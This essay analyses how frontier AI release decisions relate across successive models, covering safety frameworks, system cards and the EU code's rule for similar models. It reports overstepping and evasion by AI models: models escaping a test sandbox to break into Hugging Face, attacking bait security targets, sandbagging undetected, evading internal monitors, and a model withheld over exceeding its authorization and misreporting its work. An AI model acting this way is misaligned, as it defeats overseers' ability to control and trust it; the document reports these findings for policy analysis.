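# Does releasing one AI model mean that later ones will be judged safe to release?

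## What a release decision is, and how one could bear on the next

A company that has trained a new general-purpose AI model must decide whether to let outsiders use it, and on what terms. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide this separately for each model. For their most capable systems, called frontier models, much of the decision concerns safety: whether criminals could use the model to break into computers or build a weapon, and whether the model might do damage that nobody asked for.

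On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. On 28 September it announced that it would hold back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had planned the launch for October, so presumably the people best placed to predict a second release had expected one.

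The release of Astra did not guarantee the release of its successor. It might still have been some evidence that the successor would be safe, or have given customers a fair claim to an explanation when the company decided not to release it. Whether either is true depends on what a company decides when it releases a model.

### What the developer decides

There are several kinds of access, and a developer can grant one while refusing another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research inside sealed-off computer environments, internal deployment, and external deployment. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model for the company's own work, which can still cause harm outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI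 models on a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. A developer that decides against releasing a model may therefore still use it, and some of the risk remains. Jain made the same distinction in a statement reprinted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, saying that development has to be safe either way but that the company has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

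The narrowest release outside the company is a limited release, in which the developer picks the partners who may use the model and often restricts what they may use it for. A general release opens the model to any customer, through an app or a paid programming interface, while the model keeps running on servers the developer controls. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides again at each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options of the time on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Its standard example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, studying possible harms between releases.

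At the open end of the scale, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model. People who download the weights can weaken or remove the safety controls, as Solaiman notes, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers do not always choose when the weights become public. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

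Real releases mix these forms. OpenAI put Astra on general release, but according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, to follow. OpenAI therefore made two different release decisions about one model on the same day, depending on who would use it and for what.

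A release decision also depends on the model's safeguards. Astra's included training to refuse harmful requests, programs called classifiers that check its reasoning and actions, monitoring that can stop a task partway, and stricter limits for accounts that look risky. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to trick a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". That judgment is about the model with this particular set of protections, and it no longer applies if one of them is removed.

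### The documents and the people who sign

Companies record their reasoning about release in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a standing policy that covers every model the company builds. It names the dangers to test for and the protections required once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines Critical as an ability that could open up new routes to severe harm, and High, the lower threshold, as one that could widen existing routes. Anthropic's version is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. A system card covers one model or a small family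 of models. The developer publishes it at launch, and it reports the tests, the results, the safeguards and, if the developer is candid, the remaining weaknesses.

A company can change its framework's requirements between one model and the next, so two models with identical test results could receive different verdicts. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

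Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Company leaders also brief that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Anthropic sets out its reasoning in risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve a report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what other available models already make possible. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for an external review of a risk report, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the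 policy. Each company designed the structure in which these checks operate, and the people who judge one model are often the people who will judge the next, so they bring experience to the second decision but also have a stake in the first one having been right.

### Judged safe, turned out safe, safe everywhere

"They released it, so it's safe" conflates three claims, namely that a model was released, that it was judged safe to release, and that it turned out safe. A developer has *judged* a model safe to release when its reviewers conclude, beforehand, that the remaining risk is below their bar. A model has *turned out* safe when people have used it for some time and no serious harm has followed. The outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the review, since careless reviewers can be lucky for a year and careful ones can miss a danger that their tests gave no sign of. A decision not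 to release a model can't be checked against public use at all. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no record of public use to show whether it was too cautious.

The third claim, that a model is safe in *every* setting, is much stronger, and OpenAI did not make it for Astra. OpenAI reported in its overview that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed the model to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. That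 argument concerns how Astra is likely to behave in expected use.

How much the setting matters is clearest from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. The testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, went for the targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe the test conditions and not ordinary use, and it believed, from testing after the fact, that its production safeguards would have prevented the original incident. If so, the same model was an acceptable product with its safeguards and a burglar without them. (That belief is the company's own, about its own safeguards, so some discount is probably in order.)

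In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the picture of developers rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, one release cannot reveal a fixed level of risk that carries over to the next model.

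A complete release judgment therefore has the form *model M, with safeguards S, open to users U, at time T, carries no more risk than bar B allows*. It includes the time because attackers keep learning. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and then ran new rounds, which would be pointless if people had stopped finding new attacks.

### Four senses of "imply"

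With the judgment spelled out, one release could "imply" the next in at least four senses:

- *Logical*: having released the earlier model, the developer would contradict itself by refusing the later one.
- *Evidential*: the earlier release raises the probability that the later model is safe.
- *Normative*: like cases deserve like treatment, so a refusal needs a reason.
- *Predictive*: the developer will in fact release again.

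An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company released a model called Heron 1 to the public a year ago, and no serious harm followed. Its successor, Heron 2, is now ready. The company trained it by the same methods with more computing power, and it follows instructions a little more reliably. It can also find unknown security flaws in well-defended software without help, which Heron 1 could not do.

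Refusing to release Heron 2 would not contradict the release of Heron 1, because Heron 1 can be safe enough with its safeguards even if Heron 2 is not.

The release of Heron 1 is some evidence about Heron 2. Suppose the reviewers were initially 60% confident that their training and testing methods were sound. If the methods are sound, a model that passes the tests has a 95% chance of being safe. If they are unsound, the chance is 50%. Before launch, Heron 1 therefore had a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% chance of being safe. After its harmless year, the reviewers' confidence in the methods rises to 0.57 / 0.77, or about 74%, and the chance that the next model to pass is safe rises to about 83%.

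That is a real gain, but the result would still be far below the bar of a company that required, say, 99%. The gain also came entirely from how Heron 1 turned out. The reviewers would learn nothing from the approval itself, since they already knew their own reasons, though an outsider who trusted them might learn something. And the 95% was an estimate for models that cannot break into well-defended systems, which Heron 2 can do, so the reviewers should not simply accept the calculated 83%.

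In the normative sense, customers who relied on Heron 1 may fairly ask why they cannot have Heron 2, and the company can point to Heron 2's hacking ability. Without such a difference, the company would struggle to justify treating the two models differently. It could become consistent either by releasing Heron 2 or by admitting that it should not have released Heron 1, and the principle of treating like cases alike does not determine which it should do.

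The prediction that a model will be released depends on still other facts. If a rival is about to launch and large customers are waiting, a reasonable observer might put 80% on a release of Heron 2, perhaps with its hacking functions restricted, while thinking the safety case weaker than last year's. If the company then runs short of chips to serve another model, the forecast drops but the evidence about safety doesn't change. Company-wide policy can also change a forecast. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn of 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

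The logical sense can be dropped here. "Heron 2 is safe to release" follows from "Heron 1 is safe to release" only with an extra premise, roughly that any successor to a safe model is safe. That premise is too strong. If GPT-2 was safe to release in 2019, it would follow that every model descended from GPT-2 is safe to release, whatever that model can do. A developer could adopt a narrower rule, such as "release any model that differs from an approved one by less than this much", and a release would then follow strictly from the rule. But whether the rule is a good one is a question about evidence.

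There are four competing positions on the other senses. The first is that developers must judge every model afresh, because a new model may have abilities or habits that no test of the old one could have revealed. The second is that a judgment carries over, in whole or in part, when the new model is similar enough to the old. The third is that a record of safe releases across a series is a reason for confidence in the developer's next one. The fourth is that each release adds pressure from rivals, customers and investors to release the next, whether or not the case for safety has grown stronger.

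## The view that every model must be judged afresh

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Two weeks later its staff began using an early version of the next one, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. More testing of Opus 4.6 would not have revealed that the next model could do this.

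People who think every model needs its own judgment argue that a release judgment depends on what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what its safeguards stop, and who is trying to misuse it. All four can change from one model to the next. Suppose each had a 95% chance of being unchanged since the last review, and that they changed independently. The chance that all four were unchanged would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which is far too low when the danger is a biological weapon.

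Much of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". (A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do.) A model can also behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but rated the overall risk from misalignment as higher than for earlier models. This was because the model was so capable that its rare misbehaviour could do more damage. If a model misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but did ten times the damage each time, it would cause five times the expected harm. Anthropic also warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced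 systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk is rising.

Safeguards that suit one model may be wrong for the next. Anthropic chose not to train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on hacking tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card* that this helped the company use classifiers that trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. If Anthropic had moved those lighter classifiers to a model with stronger hacking skills, its finding that they were sufficient for Opus 5 would have been weak evidence that they were sufficient for the other model.

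Attackers change too, and later models may respond differently to being tested. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers" and expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. That is a reason not to rely on an old result, but it also complicates retesting, because a new test of a model that recognises tests might be less informative than the old test of a model that didn't.

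Lastly, the earlier judgment may have been mistaken. In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 "very low". By September the company's overall rating for misalignment was "low", one step worse. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reviewer who reused the July rating in September would have been more confident than Anthropic was by then.

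### What each framework requires

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a new type of weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes using such a model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-class specialists.

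The third threshold concerns misaligned models in positions where sabotage could do lasting harm. A model reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

The fourth is the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed is a demanding test because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

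The protections vary as much as the dangers:

- At CB-1, Anthropic commits to classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights.
- At CB-2, it extends protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses.
- For misalignment, it mainly promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them.
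- For automated research, it promises to log and analyse all critical AI development work, and to obtain at least one outside review.

Alongside these plans, Anthropic sets out stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which would require a developer to make "a strong argument" that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe. The company says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

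Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Hacking ability isn't among the four thresholds, and Anthropic says the policy did not require the restriction. A framework can therefore be in force without settling an important release decision.

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. No test score triggers a release. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

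The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is rated High if it meaningfully helps people with basic training make a known threat, and Critical if it lets experts create a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is rated High, and one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is rated Critical. In self-improvement, a model is rated High if its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

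The rules require adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical model. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The three stages in the company's November 2026 scheme add more points where judgment is needed.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the automation of AI research. A more exploratory part covers models that might undermine human control. The company runs "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining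 risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework came closest to a rule. Under it, Meta identified specific catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and classified models by how much they would help somebody cause one. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development. If the model would give significant help without being enough on its own, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. Below that level, Meta could release the model with suitable protections. Test scores alone cannot establish whether help is "significant", so most of the discretion lay with the senior managers who decided which category a model belonged in.

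The frameworks differ in what they cover, so a model could pass one company's review with an ability that another company's reviewers would have examined more closely. The final step is much the same in each framework, in that the developer is meant to assess the specific model under review, and people inside the company decide whether the protections are good enough.

### From thresholds to an overall assessment

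Anthropic's policy was once closer to a rule. As GovAI explains, the policy's first version matched levels of ability with sets of required protections, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. Reviewers had to determine which level applied to each model. They relied heavily on "rule-out" tests, which set tasks a model would need to be able to do before it could do the dangerous one. If the model failed these tests, reviewers could conclude that it was below the threshold.

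That method works only as long as models fail the tests. When a model gets nearly everything right, researchers call the test saturated, and the score no longer shows whether the model is slightly or far above the test's level. Reviewers can write harder tests, but that takes time, and the next model may saturate those too.

By February 2026 Anthropic was having this problem with its threshold for AI research. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the sabotage report on the model partly to avoid relying on those assessments alone. In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a survey of its own employees. He agreed that it could release the model with ASL-3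 protections, but thought that "the system for that has broken down".

Version 3.0 of the policy, released later that month, still requires Anthropic to say whether its models have crossed each threshold. But its main requirement is now an overall assessment of the risk that remains once the protections are in place, with an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk. If the protections for a threshold are already running, reviewers can spend less effort on whether the model has crossed it, because the answer matters less. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, though he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

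A good argument for the change is that harm depends on safeguards and circumstances as well as abilities, and a yes-or-no finding about ability leaves those out. But the change also makes the company harder to check. Outsiders can often tell when a company has broken a rule, but if they think an overall assessment is wrong, they can usually only disagree with it.

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new version. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated many of its most concrete and objectively scored tests. It therefore had to rely on trends in past scores, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff who had used the model, which it called "inherently subjective". Late in the process, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview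 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The definition of CB-2 also changed. In April 2026 it covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such groups more productive in general. Its reviewers therefore applied a higher standard, closer to giving a group continuous access to a world-leading expert, and the company rewrote the definition in May. The new wording probably describes the danger better, but it is a little uncomfortable to see a company revise a threshold after a model has arguably met its literal terms. Anyone comparing a "no" from April with a "no" from September should know that the wording changed in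 between.

### One decision step by step: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, sixty days after Opus 5. The decision to release it is a useful example because the model was an upgrade to an existing product, and upgrades might seem to need a fresh judgment least.

Anthropic and outside evaluators tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers weapons, AI research, hacking, everyday misuse, and the model's behaviour as an agent, when it carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a research organisation known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

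Some tests are automated and others need people. To test how much Mythos Preview would help biology PhD graduates construct catastrophic scenarios, Anthropic had them try it and then assessed whether their plans were feasible. All their plans had critical shortcomings, while leading experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Experts who questioned the model found it good at combining published knowledge but weak at novel work. It tended to over-engineer and was poor at distinguishing feasible plans from infeasible ones.

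Next, the reviewers compared the results with the thresholds. They treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, without necessarily being sure that it had. Anthropic had said of Mythos Preview that it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed this threshold, and had applied the protections anyway. The reviewers concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that had not reached CB-2, and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against that model.

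For automated research the answer was also no. Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic judged it far from able to replace the company's researchers, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI. The outside tests supported that finding.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1. The model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking test that Anthropic reported, although the company saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack. Its cyber safeguards enforced the same policy as those on Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily made them stricter, accepting that they would also block more harmless requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the company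 rerouted most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and planned to expand a programme giving verified professionals broader access.

The results on behaviour were mixed, and a reviewer who assumed that the newer model was safer in every respect would have been wrong. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated situations, and it was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given. But when it worked as an agent without the public product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns.

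For misalignment, Anthropic kept the overall rating of "low" from its August report, which it had written before the release. The new tests had given it no reason to change that rating.

No formula converts findings like these into a decision. In the process Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues criticise it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model affects the latest risk report. Anthropic made Opus 5.5 generally available with the restrictions on hacking and biology in place.

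The tests were new, but many of the conclusions were comparisons with earlier models, such as "about the same as Mythos 5.1" or "no worse than Opus 5". Mowshowitz had noticed the same pattern in the assessment of Opus 5. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed the thresholds that earlier models had passed, and as not having passed those that Mythos had not, because Opus 5 and Mythos were similar in ability. He thought this reasonable, but complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", which left the company "going on vibes". When evaluators can no longer get absolute answers from tests, they have to rely heavily on comparison with an earlier model, and any mistake about that model carries over into the new judgment.

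### The cost of starting again

Judging every model from scratch is slow and expensive, and it can discard what reviewers already know. Human trials for Mythos Preview took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, a copy saved partway through training. It then used automated tests to argue that the final version had comparable dangerous abilities. If reviewers have to carry findings over between two versions of one model, it seems arbitrary to forbid them to do so between two similar models.

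Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it finished one round three days late because staff needed the time to get the model to show its full abilities. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Since then developers have been releasing models and updates faster. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists full system cards alongside shorter addenda, including one that adds GPT-6.1 Terra to the GPT-6 Astra card, and an October 2026 update to two other models. Running a full set of human trials for every entry would occupy specialists who might be more useful looking for dangers nobody has tested for yet. Delay also has a commercial cost. In his November essay, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from setbacks in launching models, according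 to Scripps News.

Defenders of fresh judgment can reply that reviewers may keep their methods, their old results and their knowledge of where earlier models went wrong, as long as they don't take the old verdict as given. Anthropic used what it knew about Fable 5 to find that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, but it had to test Opus 5 to make the comparison. Anthropic also accepts that one risk analysis can cover a group of similar models if the developer justifies the grouping. Amodei, who wants legislation to require risk assessment, testing and auditing, could accept that too without giving up the principle that each model must be judged afresh.

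I think this reply answers the objection about wasted knowledge better than the objection about time and work. Comparing models takes less work than starting from nothing, but somebody still has to run the tests, and the human trials are still slow.

Whether a full reassessment is worth the money depends on how likely the new model is to have a new danger. As an invented example, suppose that a full reassessment costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of catching a danger that would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the danger is more than 1% likely to be present. For a model with a large jump in ability, where that chance might be 5%, the reassessment saves an expected $25 million. For a minor update, where the chance might be one in 10,000, it saves an expected $50,000, a hundredth of what it costs. Reviewers can't tell which kind of model they have without some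 testing, so even on this calculation every model should go through the cheaper automated tests. The developer can save money only on the slow trials that follow.

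## The view that a judgment carries over to a similar model

Many releases are small changes to a model that somebody has already assessed. A developer retrains a model to follow instructions better, connects it to a new tool, or makes a smaller and cheaper version. Four of the eight entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in late 2026 were addenda or updates to earlier system cards, and two of those four covered GPT-6 Luna. For releases like these, supporters of carry-over (relying on an earlier model's assessment for a later one) would rather test what has changed than repeat every slow trial.

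*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, supports this view in principle. It states that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Its appendices, reproduced online in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describe at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most dangers and methods. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is nearly half the time between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

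Reviewers can spend the time they save on the models that need it. Suppose a company has 1,000 days of specialist testing a year and plans ten releases, eight of them minor updates. If it divides the time equally, each release gets 100 days. If it spends 10 days on each minor update to confirm that little has changed, it has 460 days for each of the two large releases.

Carrying a judgment over is also attractive when a company trains several sizes of model together. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagined a developer about to release Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models). The developer would show that Opus is safe and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, because the smaller model is unlikely to be able to explain how to build a weapon if the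 larger one can't. It is less convincing for behaviour, since a smaller model might be easier to trick.

### The argument from a predecessor

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and similar arguments. One argument they describe is that a system is safe because it is similar to another safe system. They also describe a more modest "marginal" claim, that a system is at least as safe as the version it replaces.

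The invented model Heron 1 can show what such an argument needs. Suppose that after Heron 1's harmless year the company wants to replace it with a minor update, Heron 1.1. The case for release might be:

1. The public used Heron 1 for a year, and no serious harm came to light.
2. If Heron 1 had been unsafe, a year of use would probably have revealed it.
3. Heron 1.1 resembles Heron 1 in every respect that affects the danger, including its abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards.
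4. Heron 1.1 will have much the same users, and attackers will use much the same methods against it.
5. Therefore Heron 1.1 is probably safe enough to release.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The company can look up whether anyone reported harm, and it has some control over who the users are. But people spent the year using Heron 1, and their experience can't show that Heron 1.1 is the same.

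As an invented example, suppose the reviewers are 98% sure that Heron 1 is safe and 90% sure that nothing relevant has changed in Heron 1.1. If something has changed, they think there is a 60% chance that the update is still safe. Suppose also that the update is unsafe if Heron 1 was. The chance that Heron 1.1 is safe is then 0.98 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60), or about 94%. If more years of harmless use made the reviewers certain about Heron 1, that figure would rise to only 96%. Proof that nothing relevant had changed would raise it to 98%.

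It is in one way easier to show that two models are similar than to show that a model is safe. Reviewers can't conclude that a model is below a danger threshold unless they know which test score corresponds to real danger, and often nobody does. But they can conclude that two models are about equally capable with only a test on which a more capable model would score higher. Saturated tests don't work for this purpose either, because a more capable model would get about the same score.

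The marginal claim, "no worse than Heron 1", is also reassuring only if Heron 1 was safe enough. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often left it unclear whether anyone had properly assessed the baseline system, or what numerical limits the new one had to meet. They also found that at most a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use. Without monitoring, the first premise might be true only because nobody was looking for problems.

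A model can also stop resembling the one that was judged without a new release. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which does not change after certification. Developers keep changing AI models through further training and access to new tools. A customer who has built a product on someone else's model may not hear about a change, so the customer's own safety case may describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

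### The European rule on similar models

The EU code contains a formal version of this argument for "similarly safe or safer" models. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced abilities and could cause large-scale harm in the European market. The European Commission expects the chapter to apply to only a small number of companies, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed between five and fifteen.

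Developers apply the rule to one danger at a time. They must always consider four: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore rely on the earlier model's assessment for biological weapons and still need to do a full assessment of the new model for cyberattacks.

First, the developer needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has completed the code's full assessment with an acceptable result, if the AI Office, the Commission body that receives these assessments, has its report. It can also be a model that went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and the code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. The developer must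 also have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then show three kinds of likeness:

- *The same routes to harm.* After working through the possible risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- *No higher scores.* On quick, up-to-date tests of general ability and of the specific dangerous ability, the new model does no better than the reference. The developer may disregard negligible errors of measurement, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
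- *No other known reason for concern.* The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to make the risk materially greater.

For the last two, the developer must leave a margin for uncertainty, for example about measurement errors.

A developer that meets these conditions has fewer duties. It does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that danger before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, it also does not have to send the AI Office the updated report otherwise due every six months for the developer's most capable models.

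The developer still has to identify the risks, run the quick tests, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office why the reference model and the new model qualify.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, shows how a company might do this. For a similar model, the company would run lighter tests to confirm that it stays within established limits. The company would cut back outside evaluation and monitoring for the dangers concerned, and carry out full assessments for all the others. It would also run quick tests during development, for instance whenever effective compute doubled, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently the developer uses it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) relies on the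 same part of the code, under which the results of light tests help determine how extensive later tests should be.

The condition on scores makes the rule fairly strict. It covers general ability as well as dangerous ability, so a flagship model that is clearly better than its predecessor will usually fail the condition for every type of danger. For instance, Anthropic would have struggled to use Opus 5 as the reference for Opus 5.5 on cyberattacks unless the gains in hacking ability were trivial. The rule mostly helps with cheaper versions and minor updates, and helps little with the more capable successors that people argue about.

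The drafters also seem to have limited how far a developer can extend a comparison. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that relied on the exemptions has not. On the natural reading, such a model can't serve as the reference for a third, which should stop small increases from adding up over a chain of comparisons.

The exemption for older models is harder to defend. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the assessment that the new model's developer is skipping. This is the unexamined baseline that Lee and colleagues warn about. The exemption matters less each year, because developers can use an old reference only for a new model that is barely more capable, and in late 2026 no model near the frontier meets that condition.

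A more lasting objection to the third condition is that a developer that hasn't looked for a change in its model's behaviour won't know of one. Independent evaluators might find the change, but the rule doesn't require the developer to bring them in. The public might not see the reasoning either, because the developer doesn't have to publish the summary. A supporter could answer that good evaluators are scarce and that the AI Office can still read the justification. That answer works best if the AI Office has enough staff to question the justification, and the drafting chairs called for many more staff.

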